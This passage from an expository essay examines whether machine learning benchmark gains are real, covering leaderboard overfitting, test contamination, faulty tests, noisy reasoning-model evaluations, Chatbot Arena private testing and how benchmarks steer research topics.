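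A simpler agent called AIDE did not gain in the same way. Its average win rate was 51.2 per cent alone, 51.0 per cent when it could search the public material, and 46.9 per cent when Li and colleagues gave it the most popular public programs. Those programs raised its win rate from 48 to 67 per cent on the four contests with tabular data, but lowered it from 61 to 16 per cent on the three text classification contests. With so few contests, the exact figures mean little. Li and colleagues also report that AIDE improved on most of their other measures when it had public material. Still, an agent with limited time can do worse if it tries to adapt a complicated program and can't get it to work.

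All these agents used a model released in April 2025, and stronger models may make better use of other people's code. The agents in both studies also had nothing to gain by keeping results secret, because Ning and colleagues' specialists were one team and CoMind's rivals were people who had already posted their work. The studies can therefore show whether information helps a competitor that receives it, but not whether mandatory sharing would discourage competitors from producing it.

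### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign whole crowds to different sharing rules. People in the same crowd influence one another, so a thousand entrants in one contest count as a single observation. Many separate crowds would work on the same task with the same computing budget. Entrants in some crowds would see none of each other's results until the end. Others would see only scores, full code after a delay, or full code and failed attempts immediately. The experimenters would score the final entries on data that no entrant had seen, and record how soon each crowd reached a given score and how many different approaches it tried. They would need at least two tasks, one that rewards adding up small improvements and one where the best solution looks nothing like the first good one.

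This experiment is already affordable with AI agents. Runpod put the price of eight H100s at about $20 an hour, so a Parameter Golf trial with ten minutes of training and up to ten of evaluation costs less than $7. A run of 200 trials would cost about $1,300, and 20 runs under each of the four rules would cost about $107,000, less than half the credit that participants used in the original contest. The agents would cost extra. Twenty runs per rule would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two rules.

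Measuring how sharing affects effort would require human participants, because people can decide that a contest isn't worth entering if rivals will copy their work. A study with people would need dozens of contests like Boudreau and Lakhani's, each with its own entrants and prize. The contests would have to last months instead of two weeks, so that a crowd that settled early on one approach had time to run out of improvements while others were still exploring.

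## Whether the reported gains are real

A method can set a leaderboard record because it is better or because it happened to suit the questions on that test. When hundreds of groups compete, luck almost certainly raises the winning score, even if every group is honest, because the luckiest of several equally good entries ranks first.

### The luck of the best score

Suppose 300 groups enter methods that are equally good. Each has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, which is the share it would get right on an endless supply of new items. If a method's true accuracy is *a* and the test has *n* items, its score varies around *a* with a standard deviation of

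√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With 10,000 items, the standard deviation of a score is 0.4 percentage points, so any one method's score is usually close to its true accuracy. But the highest of 300 independent scores is, on average, about 2.9 standard deviations above the true value. If every method's true accuracy were 80 per cent, the winner would score about 81.2 per cent, and the extra 1.2 points would disappear on a new test.

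Luck matters far more on a small test. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard deviation of a method's score is 9.1 points, and the top score among 300 equally accurate methods would be about 26 points too high.

Both figures assume that methods make their mistakes independently, but real methods don't. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Horia Mania and his co-authors, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85 per cent of pictures, against 62 per cent if they had erred independently. For equally accurate models, that is a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors.

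If a test happens to contain many blurry photographs, models with similar errors all lose points, so only luck they don't share can put one ahead of the others. With a correlation of ρ, the winner's lucky margin shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), which is 0.63 here. The 1.2 points become about 0.7, and the 26 points become about 17. The 17 is only an illustration, since it applies a correlation from ImageNet to a different kind of test. Luck also matters less when the methods differ in quality, because one that is several points better will usually win anyway.

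### Adaptive overfitting

That calculation assumes that the groups chose their methods before seeing any scores. In practice, a group changes its program, looks at the new score, and keeps the change if the score rose. After many rounds, the program may fit the peculiarities of one test set, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting.

In an extreme case, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can beat chance by using the scores from repeated submissions. Suppose the contestant submits random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The score will typically be about 0.4 percentage points above or below 50 per cent. If it is below, the contestant swaps every yes and no to bring it above. After 1,000 submissions, the contestant takes the majority answer to each question from the resulting sets of answers. Each set is only slightly better than chance on this test, but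 the majority vote combines these small advantages and scores about 60 per cent, although it would still score about 50 per cent on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran an attack on a leaderboard with Kaggle's rules, and its scores became much less accurate as submissions accumulated. They also proposed a rule, the Ladder, that limits the damage. A team sees a new score, rounded, only if its submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. The contestant with random answers would get the same reply almost every time and wouldn't know which sets of answers to reverse. With a margin of one point, a team can improve at most about 100 times, so it can learn only a limited amount about the answer key however often it submits.

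The table shows how the possible error grows with the number of submissions, *k*, on a test of 10,000 items. The formulas leave out constants, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

| Submissions | Methods fixed in advance: √((log *k*)/*n*) | Worst adaptive case: √(*k*/*n*) | Ladder: ((log *k*)/*n*)^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 10 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 32 points | 8.8 points |
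| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 100 points | 9.7 points |

The Ladder can offer this guarantee because it only keeps the best score so far accurate and does not estimate the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt prove that no rule could bring the error below the order given in the first column.

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that lets participants overfit severely when the test set is small.

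When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed, because the contestants had not overfitted much.

### New tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether years of competition had made the two most popular image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, unreliable. They repeated the original procedures to build new test sets, with 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. They then ran about a decade's worth of models on the new test sets.

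Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score (%) | New score (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
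| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |

The newest models' scores generally fell least on the new tests. If adaptive overfitting had caused the falls, those models should have fallen furthest, because researchers had tuned them after the most rounds of feedback. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, ImageNet scores returned nearly to their original level.

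This is good evidence that the gains were real, and it supports the expectation that better methods keep their rank. It also shows that an exact score means little, since two groups of careful people followed the same instructions and produced tests on which scores differed by as much as about five years of progress in the field. The overall order held, but PNASNet and NASNet-A changed places at the top. They had been only 0.4 points apart, a gap that many papers would report as a new record.

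### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Researchers can use Kaggle contests to study overfitting without building new tests. Like the Netflix Prize, these contests publicly show scores on one part of the test items and choose the winner by scores on another part, which is kept private. Kaggle divides the items at random, so a gap between an entry's public and private scores is a sign of overfitting.

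*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the four largest of these, which drew up to 35,000 submissions each, private scores rose along with public ones. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four contests showed a gap between public and private scores of only about one percentage point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

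Five of the 34 contests had large average gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random. The other four had small test sets, including one with 90 public items and one with about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, says that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its examples are the contests with the largest gaps between public and final scores, so they don't show how much overfitting occurs in a typical contest. Individual teams do overfit, though. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a 2014 contest in which nearly 2,000 participants tried to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to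 raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

It is only partly clear why the worst case rarely happens. One reason is that models make similar errors, as Mania and his co-authors showed. Another is that almost nobody submits random answers on purpose. Contestants also look mainly at whether they beat the previous best and ignore most of the other information in their scores, which makes an ordinary leaderboard work a little like the Ladder.

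### Weak comparisons

Even if a method keeps its lead on new data, the lead may come from something other than the idea in the paper. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that had re-examined results across machine learning. It found little evidence of adaptive overfitting on popular benchmarks but many unfair comparisons. Authors often tune their own method carefully but barely tune the older one they compare it with.

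In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorization, a standard older method, outperformed all the newer methods that researchers had re-examined. In one area of information retrieval, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network published through 2019. In metric learning, which trains a program to judge how similar two items are, most of the claimed improvement disappeared when reviewers gave all the methods the same underlying network and tuning budget.

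Scoring can also vary between papers. Translation researchers use a measure called BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human translation. Details such as capitalization and how the text is split into words can move the score by 1.8 points. On one popular benchmark, the gap between first and second place was 0.14.

The compute view would predict the metric-learning result, since the newer methods had won partly by using better networks and more tuning. The field had still progressed, because someone had invented those better networks, but the papers that used them credited the improvement to the wrong idea.

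### Contaminated and faulty tests

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together let a test score represent performance on new data. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent samples from the same population as the new data, and there must be enough of them. The conditions need not hold exactly, as ImageNet showed, but tests of language models often violate the first and third badly.

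Contamination breaks the first. The training data for a large language model includes much of the public web, where test questions and answers are often available. If a model would answer a share *a* of new questions correctly and has memorised a random share *c* of the test, its score is

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

A model with a true accuracy of 55 per cent that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test scores 64 per cent, and so ranks above a model that has memorised none and scores its true accuracy of 60 per cent. The ImageNet contestants, whose rankings Hardt defends, had all trained on the same pictures, so none of them could gain an advantage this way.

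Outsiders can rarely measure *c*, because most leading developers keep their training data secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects indirect evidence from other papers. Searches have found an overlap of more than 45 per cent between question-answering benchmarks and text that models may have trained on, though an overlap doesn't show that a model remembers what it saw. In another study, GPT-4 supplied 57 per cent of the answers that researchers had hidden in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Wohnig and colleagues propose their own testing platform as the solution.

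A benchmark's tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model must change the code to fix a bug, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability, and in September 2026 Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

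The 82 faulty problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solves them may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, so a gain from 80 to 85 per cent could partly reflect memory. But a rise from 20 to 60 per cent can't come from those problems alone. The auditors chose problems that models found hard, so faulty tests are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark.

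### Re-tests of reasoning models

After DeepSeek published R1, dozens of groups reported improving small reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested several of these models under the same conditions. Many of the original papers had relied on AIME 2024 (30 problems) or AMC 2023 (40 problems).

A language model picks its words partly at random, using a starting number called the random seed, so its answers to the same test can change with the seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the score on a test of 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably ranges.

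Other settings that researchers often treat as minor also changed the scores. Varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, changed them by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed them by up to 8 points. The original papers used different temperatures and testing software, and some averaged 64 attempts at each problem while others used only one.

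Hochlehnert and colleagues then compared 1.5-billion-parameter models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On AIME 2024, these models scored within the range that DeepSeek's model reached by chance. Reinforcement learning gave the distilled models little or no statistically significant gain. It helped more when groups started from an ordinary base model, but the resulting models often still scored worse than models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Models trained by reinforcement learning also lost a good deal of accuracy on AIME 2025, a newer contest, while supervised fine-tuning gave steadier gains.

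Open-Reasoner-Zero was one consistent exception, and it stayed competitive when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it. The retests show that many groups working on the same task can publish a lot of small "improvements" that nobody can distinguish from noise. Because the retests covered small models, which other groups had the computing power to run, they don't show that reinforcement learning fails in large ones.

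A real improvement could also have a misleading explanation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 29.1 points when they used the usual rewards for correct answers, and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random.

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training instead brought out habits the model already had. It began to reason by writing computer code more often, and it usually did better when it wrote code. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3, did not improve in the same way. If a paper tests a new training method only on Qwen and reports a gain of 20 points, much of that gain may not come from the method.

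Memorisation may also have contributed to the gains. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. It completed more than half of the questions word for word, but none from a test published after the model's release. Trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

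### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some leaderboards ask people which answers they prefer instead of using a fixed answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns millions of these votes into ratings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who consistently preferred such leaderboards to fixed benchmarks even though they distrusted rankings in general.

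Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test many models privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

How much luck this adds depends on the number of votes. Suppose the 27 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. The random error in each rating would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest-rated version would look about 13 points better than it is. That is equivalent to winning 52 per cent of votes instead of 50. It could change the order near the top, where ratings are close, but it wouldn't turn a mediocre model into a leader. New votes after release would gradually remove the advantage gained by luck.

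Private testing can bring a more lasting advantage too, because developers learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate roughly doubled on a related test judged by a language model. Such a model really is better at scoring well with this kind of judge, but it may be no better at anything else.

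LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer was welcome to submit more models. In its view, a developer that chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use.

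The reply answers the complaint about secrecy better than the statistical one. An open invitation to test 27 versions still favours companies that can afford to make that many. But if the site bases its published rating mainly on votes cast after a model's release, luck inflates the rating only slightly, and the remaining advantage of testing many versions is learning what voters like.

### How many tests a developer would have to learn

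Many rankings of language models combine scores from dozens of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It assumes the worst case, in which training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and leaves all other scores, including those of rival models, unchanged.

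When a benchmark score is a simple average across tasks, a developer can raise it most by training on the tasks where its model has the most room to improve. Suppose there are 57 subjects and the model trails the leader by an average of 5 points, or 285 points in total. If training adds 40 points in each of the model's weakest subjects, the developer needs to train on only eight of them to close the gap.

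Some rankings use the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across tasks. A perfect score on a task adds little to this rate if the model was already near the top on that task. Other rankings compare models in pairs and put first the model that does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need under each rule.

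| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean win rate is clearly the hardest to manipulate, but the median model is a poor guide to the risk, because most of the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, are far from the top and their developers have little reason to manipulate the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues also found that 44 models, or about 1 per cent, could reach first place under the average score by training on five tasks or fewer. About half as many could do so under the mean win rate. A strong model may therefore need only a little contamination to finish first under any of the rules.

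The mean win rate is also one of the ranking rules under which adding a weak model can change the order of the models above it. Partly for that reason, HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, used average scores for its newer ranking in 2025. Gordienko and colleagues measured how much contamination it would take to change a ranking, but their results don't show that any developer has changed one this way.

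### Racing and quality in structural biology

Competition may also lower quality by making researchers hurry. This is hard to measure in AI because papers have no standard score for careful work. Structural biology has such scores. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit their model in the Protein Data Bank, along with measures of how detailed it is and how well it fits the experimental data.

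Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated each project's likely importance from what scientists already knew about the protein. More promising projects attracted more competitors, took less time and produced lower-quality structures. Teams published earlier because they risked losing credit to a rival if they kept refining their models.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins might be harder to study by looking at structural genomics groups. Funders asked these groups to determine many structures, and their members' careers depended less on publishing first. The tendency for promising projects to be done quickly and poorly was much weaker in these groups. That makes hurry a more likely explanation than difficulty, though the groups may have differed in other ways, such as equipment and choice of projects.

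The result applies only partly to AI, because a benchmark record can be broken every week, whereas a protein's structure can be published first only once. A rushed leaderboard entry may also score poorly, which gives researchers a reason to keep working on it. But researchers in a hurry could still do less of the work that a leaderboard doesn't score, such as tuning older methods properly or running a test ten times. Liao and colleagues and Hochlehnert and colleagues found faults of this kind, though neither group measured whether the researchers had been in a hurry.

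### Telling a real gain from a lucky one

Fresh test items are the most direct check on memorised answers and adaptive overfitting. Their difficulty may differ from the old test's, as Recht and colleagues found, so comparing how several models rank is safer than looking at how far one score falls. The new test also needs enough items. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search-engine benchmark where the entry that ranked first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few private queries.

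If two methods are each about 80 per cent accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a test needs about 10,000 items for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point. If their errors were independent, the test would need about 25,000. If both methods are 50 per cent accurate and the correlation is 0.6, a test of 30 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

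Keeping the new items secret doesn't protect them forever. By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs contests in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The choice of new items can also favour some models over others. Wohnig and colleagues complain that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage to any other model of equal ability. Some benchmarks keep adding questions that defeat the latest models, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

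Repeating a test with different random seeds shows how much a score varies when nothing else has changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging these runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions happen to be on the test. If a model always solves the same 15 of 30 problems, it will score 50 per cent in every run, even if another 30 problems would have given 35 or 65. Testing one finished model repeatedly also misses differences between training runs. To measure those, a group must train the model several times, which few can afford for large models.

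Equally tuned baselines show whether a new idea beats what older methods could achieve with the same effort. Groups can give each method the same compute, number of trials and starting model, but a fixed budget may still favour a method that needs little tuning, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method best. *Spurious Rewards* suggests adding a version that should not work, such as training with random rewards. If that version gains almost as much as the real one, the paper's idea explains little of the improvement. A fair baseline can't correct for contamination if the starting model's training data included the test.

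Independent reruns catch programming errors, missing details and results that depend on one laboratory's computers. A group that builds everything itself checks more than one that starts from the published code and model, but it has a harder time finding the cause of a failure. Even a complete rerun can repeat an error in the benchmark. A second laboratory running SWE-bench Verified, for example, would use the same faulty tests and get the same score.

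## Whether the shared task steers the field

A field could measure its progress on one task perfectly and still neglect others that matter more. Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for some of this neglect, but the fact that many researchers work on a benchmark doesn't show that it drew them to the problem. People may take up a problem because it has a benchmark, or they may find a method that works and then look for tasks where it scores well.

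The order of events gives some clues. DARPA chose speech transcription before statistical methods had won any of its contests, and laboratories then joined. The ImageNet contest, by contrast, drew few teams in its first two years, before a neural network won it. In vision, a method's success seems to have attracted researchers more than the existence of a test did, although few people would have believed in the method without the test.

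### The concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used as benchmarks. The study covers 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to a later summary with the same title (Koch, 2023). It sorts the papers into about 130 communities, each working on one task.

To measure how unevenly a community used its datasets, Koch and his co-authors calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Pick two datasets at random (the same one may come up twice) and note the difference in how many papers use them. The coefficient is

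average difference between two datasets / (2 × average number of papers per dataset)

Suppose 100 papers on a task use five datasets. If each dataset appears in 20 papers, every difference is zero, and so is the coefficient. If the counts are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, the average difference is 20 and the average use is also 20, so the coefficient is 20/40, or 0.5. If all 100 papers use one dataset, the coefficient is 0.8, the highest value possible with five datasets.

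Koch told AIhub in *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that concentration within these communities had been rising since 2015. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for half or more of all use, and most of the 12 were in that group because of one or two datasets each.

The coefficient can rise even if nobody switches to a more popular dataset. If five new datasets appear in the second example and one paper uses each, the coefficient goes from 0.5 to 0.69, although the older datasets have lost no papers. This may explain part of the rise, since Koch also told AIhub that researchers were creating datasets that hardly anybody used.

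He gave two reasons for the concentration. First, a good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations have data such as recordings from self-driving cars. Second, a researcher who knows of a dataset that suits the problem better may still use the famous one because reviewers recognise it. Many communities preferred datasets built by other communities for different tasks. Language researchers did this less and created more of their own.

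Reviewers' expectations plausibly steer researchers toward a benchmark, but they affect which data a researcher uses after choosing a task. Koch and colleagues measured concentration within each task, so a high coefficient can't show that a benchmark drew anyone away from another problem. Their finding about institutions bears more directly on which problems researchers choose. Companies and American universities collect data on problems that matter to them, and Koch suspects that the field would study different questions if others made the datasets. He said that the study measured the risk of such distortion and had not shown that any had occurred.

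### Benchmarks that few people used

Many new benchmarks attract few results, so creating one is not enough to redirect research. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, found that only 1,935 of 3,765 vision and language benchmarks on Papers With Code, or 51 per cent, had results from three or more different dates.

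The study tracked how the record changed over time on 654 of the busier benchmarks and sorted these histories by shape. The table adds up to 1,079 because a benchmark that uses several measures has several histories.

| Shape of the record over time | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| An early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

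A flat record can mean that scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, that nobody knows how to do better, or that people have stopped trying. We can't tell which from the shape of the record alone, so 35 per cent is not necessarily the share of benchmarks that researchers had solved.

The sudden jumps are some evidence that researchers start with a method and then pick tasks to try it on. When a record hardly moves for years and then leaps, the cause may be a technique brought in from another area. Ott and colleagues mention two such transfers, convolutional networks from vision to text and transformers from text to vision. But a curve doesn't show where a technique came from, and some jumps must be the work of a group that had worked on the task throughout.

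Papers With Code missed many results. Ott's team chose 20 datasets at random and read 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new record that was valid at the time. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain records, and the site had 95, or about a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to about a half. Some of the benchmarks that looked neglected had probably been used in papers the site missed.

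Ott's team also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Ten popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with four unpopular ones. Starting out as part of a competition made no apparent difference. A leaderboard may attract groups, but a team also has more reason to build a leaderboard if it expects many groups to use its dataset.

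In an earlier study, the same researchers had asked clinicians which of their tasks they most wanted AI to take over. Paperwork and administration ranked high, but no benchmark covered them. Benchmark makers may have preferred tasks with easily available data. If researchers follow the benchmarks, this preference would steer research away from what clinicians need.

### What companies choose to publicise

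Since these studies, companies have begun announcing most new records themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63 per cent were used by only one developer each, and 39 per cent appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 47 per cent of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16 per cent.

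One uneven distribution can produce both this result and the concentration that Koch's team found, though they look like opposites. Nearly every developer reports a few famous tests and then adds several that hardly anyone else uses. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 11 releases from between April 2025 and March 2026 for the benchmarks in its sample. Eight included results for MMLU (2020) or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

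Readers can't tell from an announcement whether a company trained its model with the reported tests in mind or picked them afterwards. The tests steered the work only in the first case. Baack and colleagues show that developers describe tests to suit the occasion. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 54 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or the skills of AI agents, and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence".

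Developers also report their models' results on benchmarks they wholly or partly created themselves. This was true of 36 of the 231 benchmarks, ten of them made by OpenAI. Among Western developers' benchmarks released in 2025, 65 per cent of the authors worked in industry. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning date from 2025, when companies were promoting agents that carry out long tasks. In cases like these, the company probably chose its direction before the benchmark was made.

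### Ideas with no benchmark to win

If scores decide which work gets published and funded, a field may lose ideas that nobody yet knows how to score. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a 2026 paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, makes this argument using exaptation, a biological term for the reuse of a trait for something other than what it evolved for. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. An idea can be reused in the same way only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime, and Lotfi and colleagues think that benchmarks lead researchers to abandon low-scoring ideas sooner.

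Their best example is backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter of a neural network. Its core mathematics appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the idea to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, but it became popular in machine learning only in 1986. Researchers couldn't have set up a contest to find it because they didn't know what the field was missing.

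Some of their other examples are weaker. U-Net, a network for outlining cells in microscope images, won a cell-tracking contest before it became the core of many image generators. The attention mechanism, which transformers depend on, came from machine translation, where researchers had used shared datasets and one main score for years. In both cases, people competing on a narrow task produced something of much wider use.

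All these ideas also survived, as Lotfi and colleagues admit. They compare the ideas that were lost to extinct species. Nobody can say which species would have mattered, but most people accept that losing many at once is a risk. Suppose a field drops 200 lines of work a year because of low scores, and one in 200 would have become essential later. The field then loses an average of one essential idea a year. To save it, the field would have to fund the other 199 as well. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on the one-in-200 figure, which nobody knows.

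Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence of narrowing from an analysis of 110,000 AI papers by Klinger and colleagues (2020), which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. They accept that the price of compute and the success of neural networks contributed to this.

They want to keep benchmarks and add other ways for work to succeed. A conference with 100 places, for example, could give 50 to the papers that reviewers rate most novel and 50 to those with the best results. A paper that ranked fifth for novelty and 800th for results would get in, though it would probably be rejected if the two rankings were averaged. The conference could also draw lots among papers of nearly equal quality, because hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same easy signals, so their errors don't cancel out.

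Some of the proposals concern money and careers. Funders would support exploratory work for a limited time and later check what came of it. Reviewers would give credit for showing that a common assumption is false, even when the paper offers no replacement. Reviewers who write especially thorough reports could receive citations for them. In support, Lotfi and colleagues mention Zollman's finding that less connected groups settle on the right answer more often, but Rosenstock and colleagues showed that this result is fragile. The case for separate rankings doesn't depend on it, since everyone could still read everyone else's work.

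### Where few-shot learning and reasoning came from

The obvious reply is that work to raise scores on narrow benchmarks led to general-purpose models. Lotfi and colleagues answer that researchers used benchmarks to select among ideas from earlier, freer research. The origins of two recent model abilities can help test both claims.

Few-shot learning is a model's ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it on a large scale with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word. A team that wanted first place on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, would have had no reason to build such a model. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the record was 89.0, held by a model trained on the tasks themselves.

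Competition on shared tasks still produced most of the parts of GPT-3, though not the decision to make a next-word predictor so large. GPT-3 was a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 with record scores in translation. Speech recognition programs had used next-word prediction for decades to choose between words that sound alike. OpenAI also used existing benchmarks to show what GPT-3 could do.

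The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS that year despite trailing on one leaderboard, so leaderboards did not stop the field from recognising it. But few groups could have afforded the experiment. Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that rich laboratories can escape the pressure of benchmarks. If only those laboratories can explore, the field will explore only the questions that interest them.

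Reasoning training is much closer to leaderboard work. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. A Google team led by Jason Wei reported in 2022 that a large model's accuracy on it rose from 18 to 57 per cent when the examples in its input included worked steps. Researchers then began to train models on worked solutions that reached the right answer. In early 2024 DeepSeek first tried GRPO, the method it later used to train R1, on mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI never published how it trained o1-preview, so part of the history is missing.

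Here the benchmarks supplied the problems and a way to notice progress. They also supplied the reward for training, because a program can check a numerical answer. Models that learned to reason this way also improved at other things, which supports the reply that narrow work can have broad results. But there is also evidence of steering, since reasoning training began with mathematics and code because their answers could be checked automatically, and announcements still emphasize those subjects. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 as testing mathematics at least in part.

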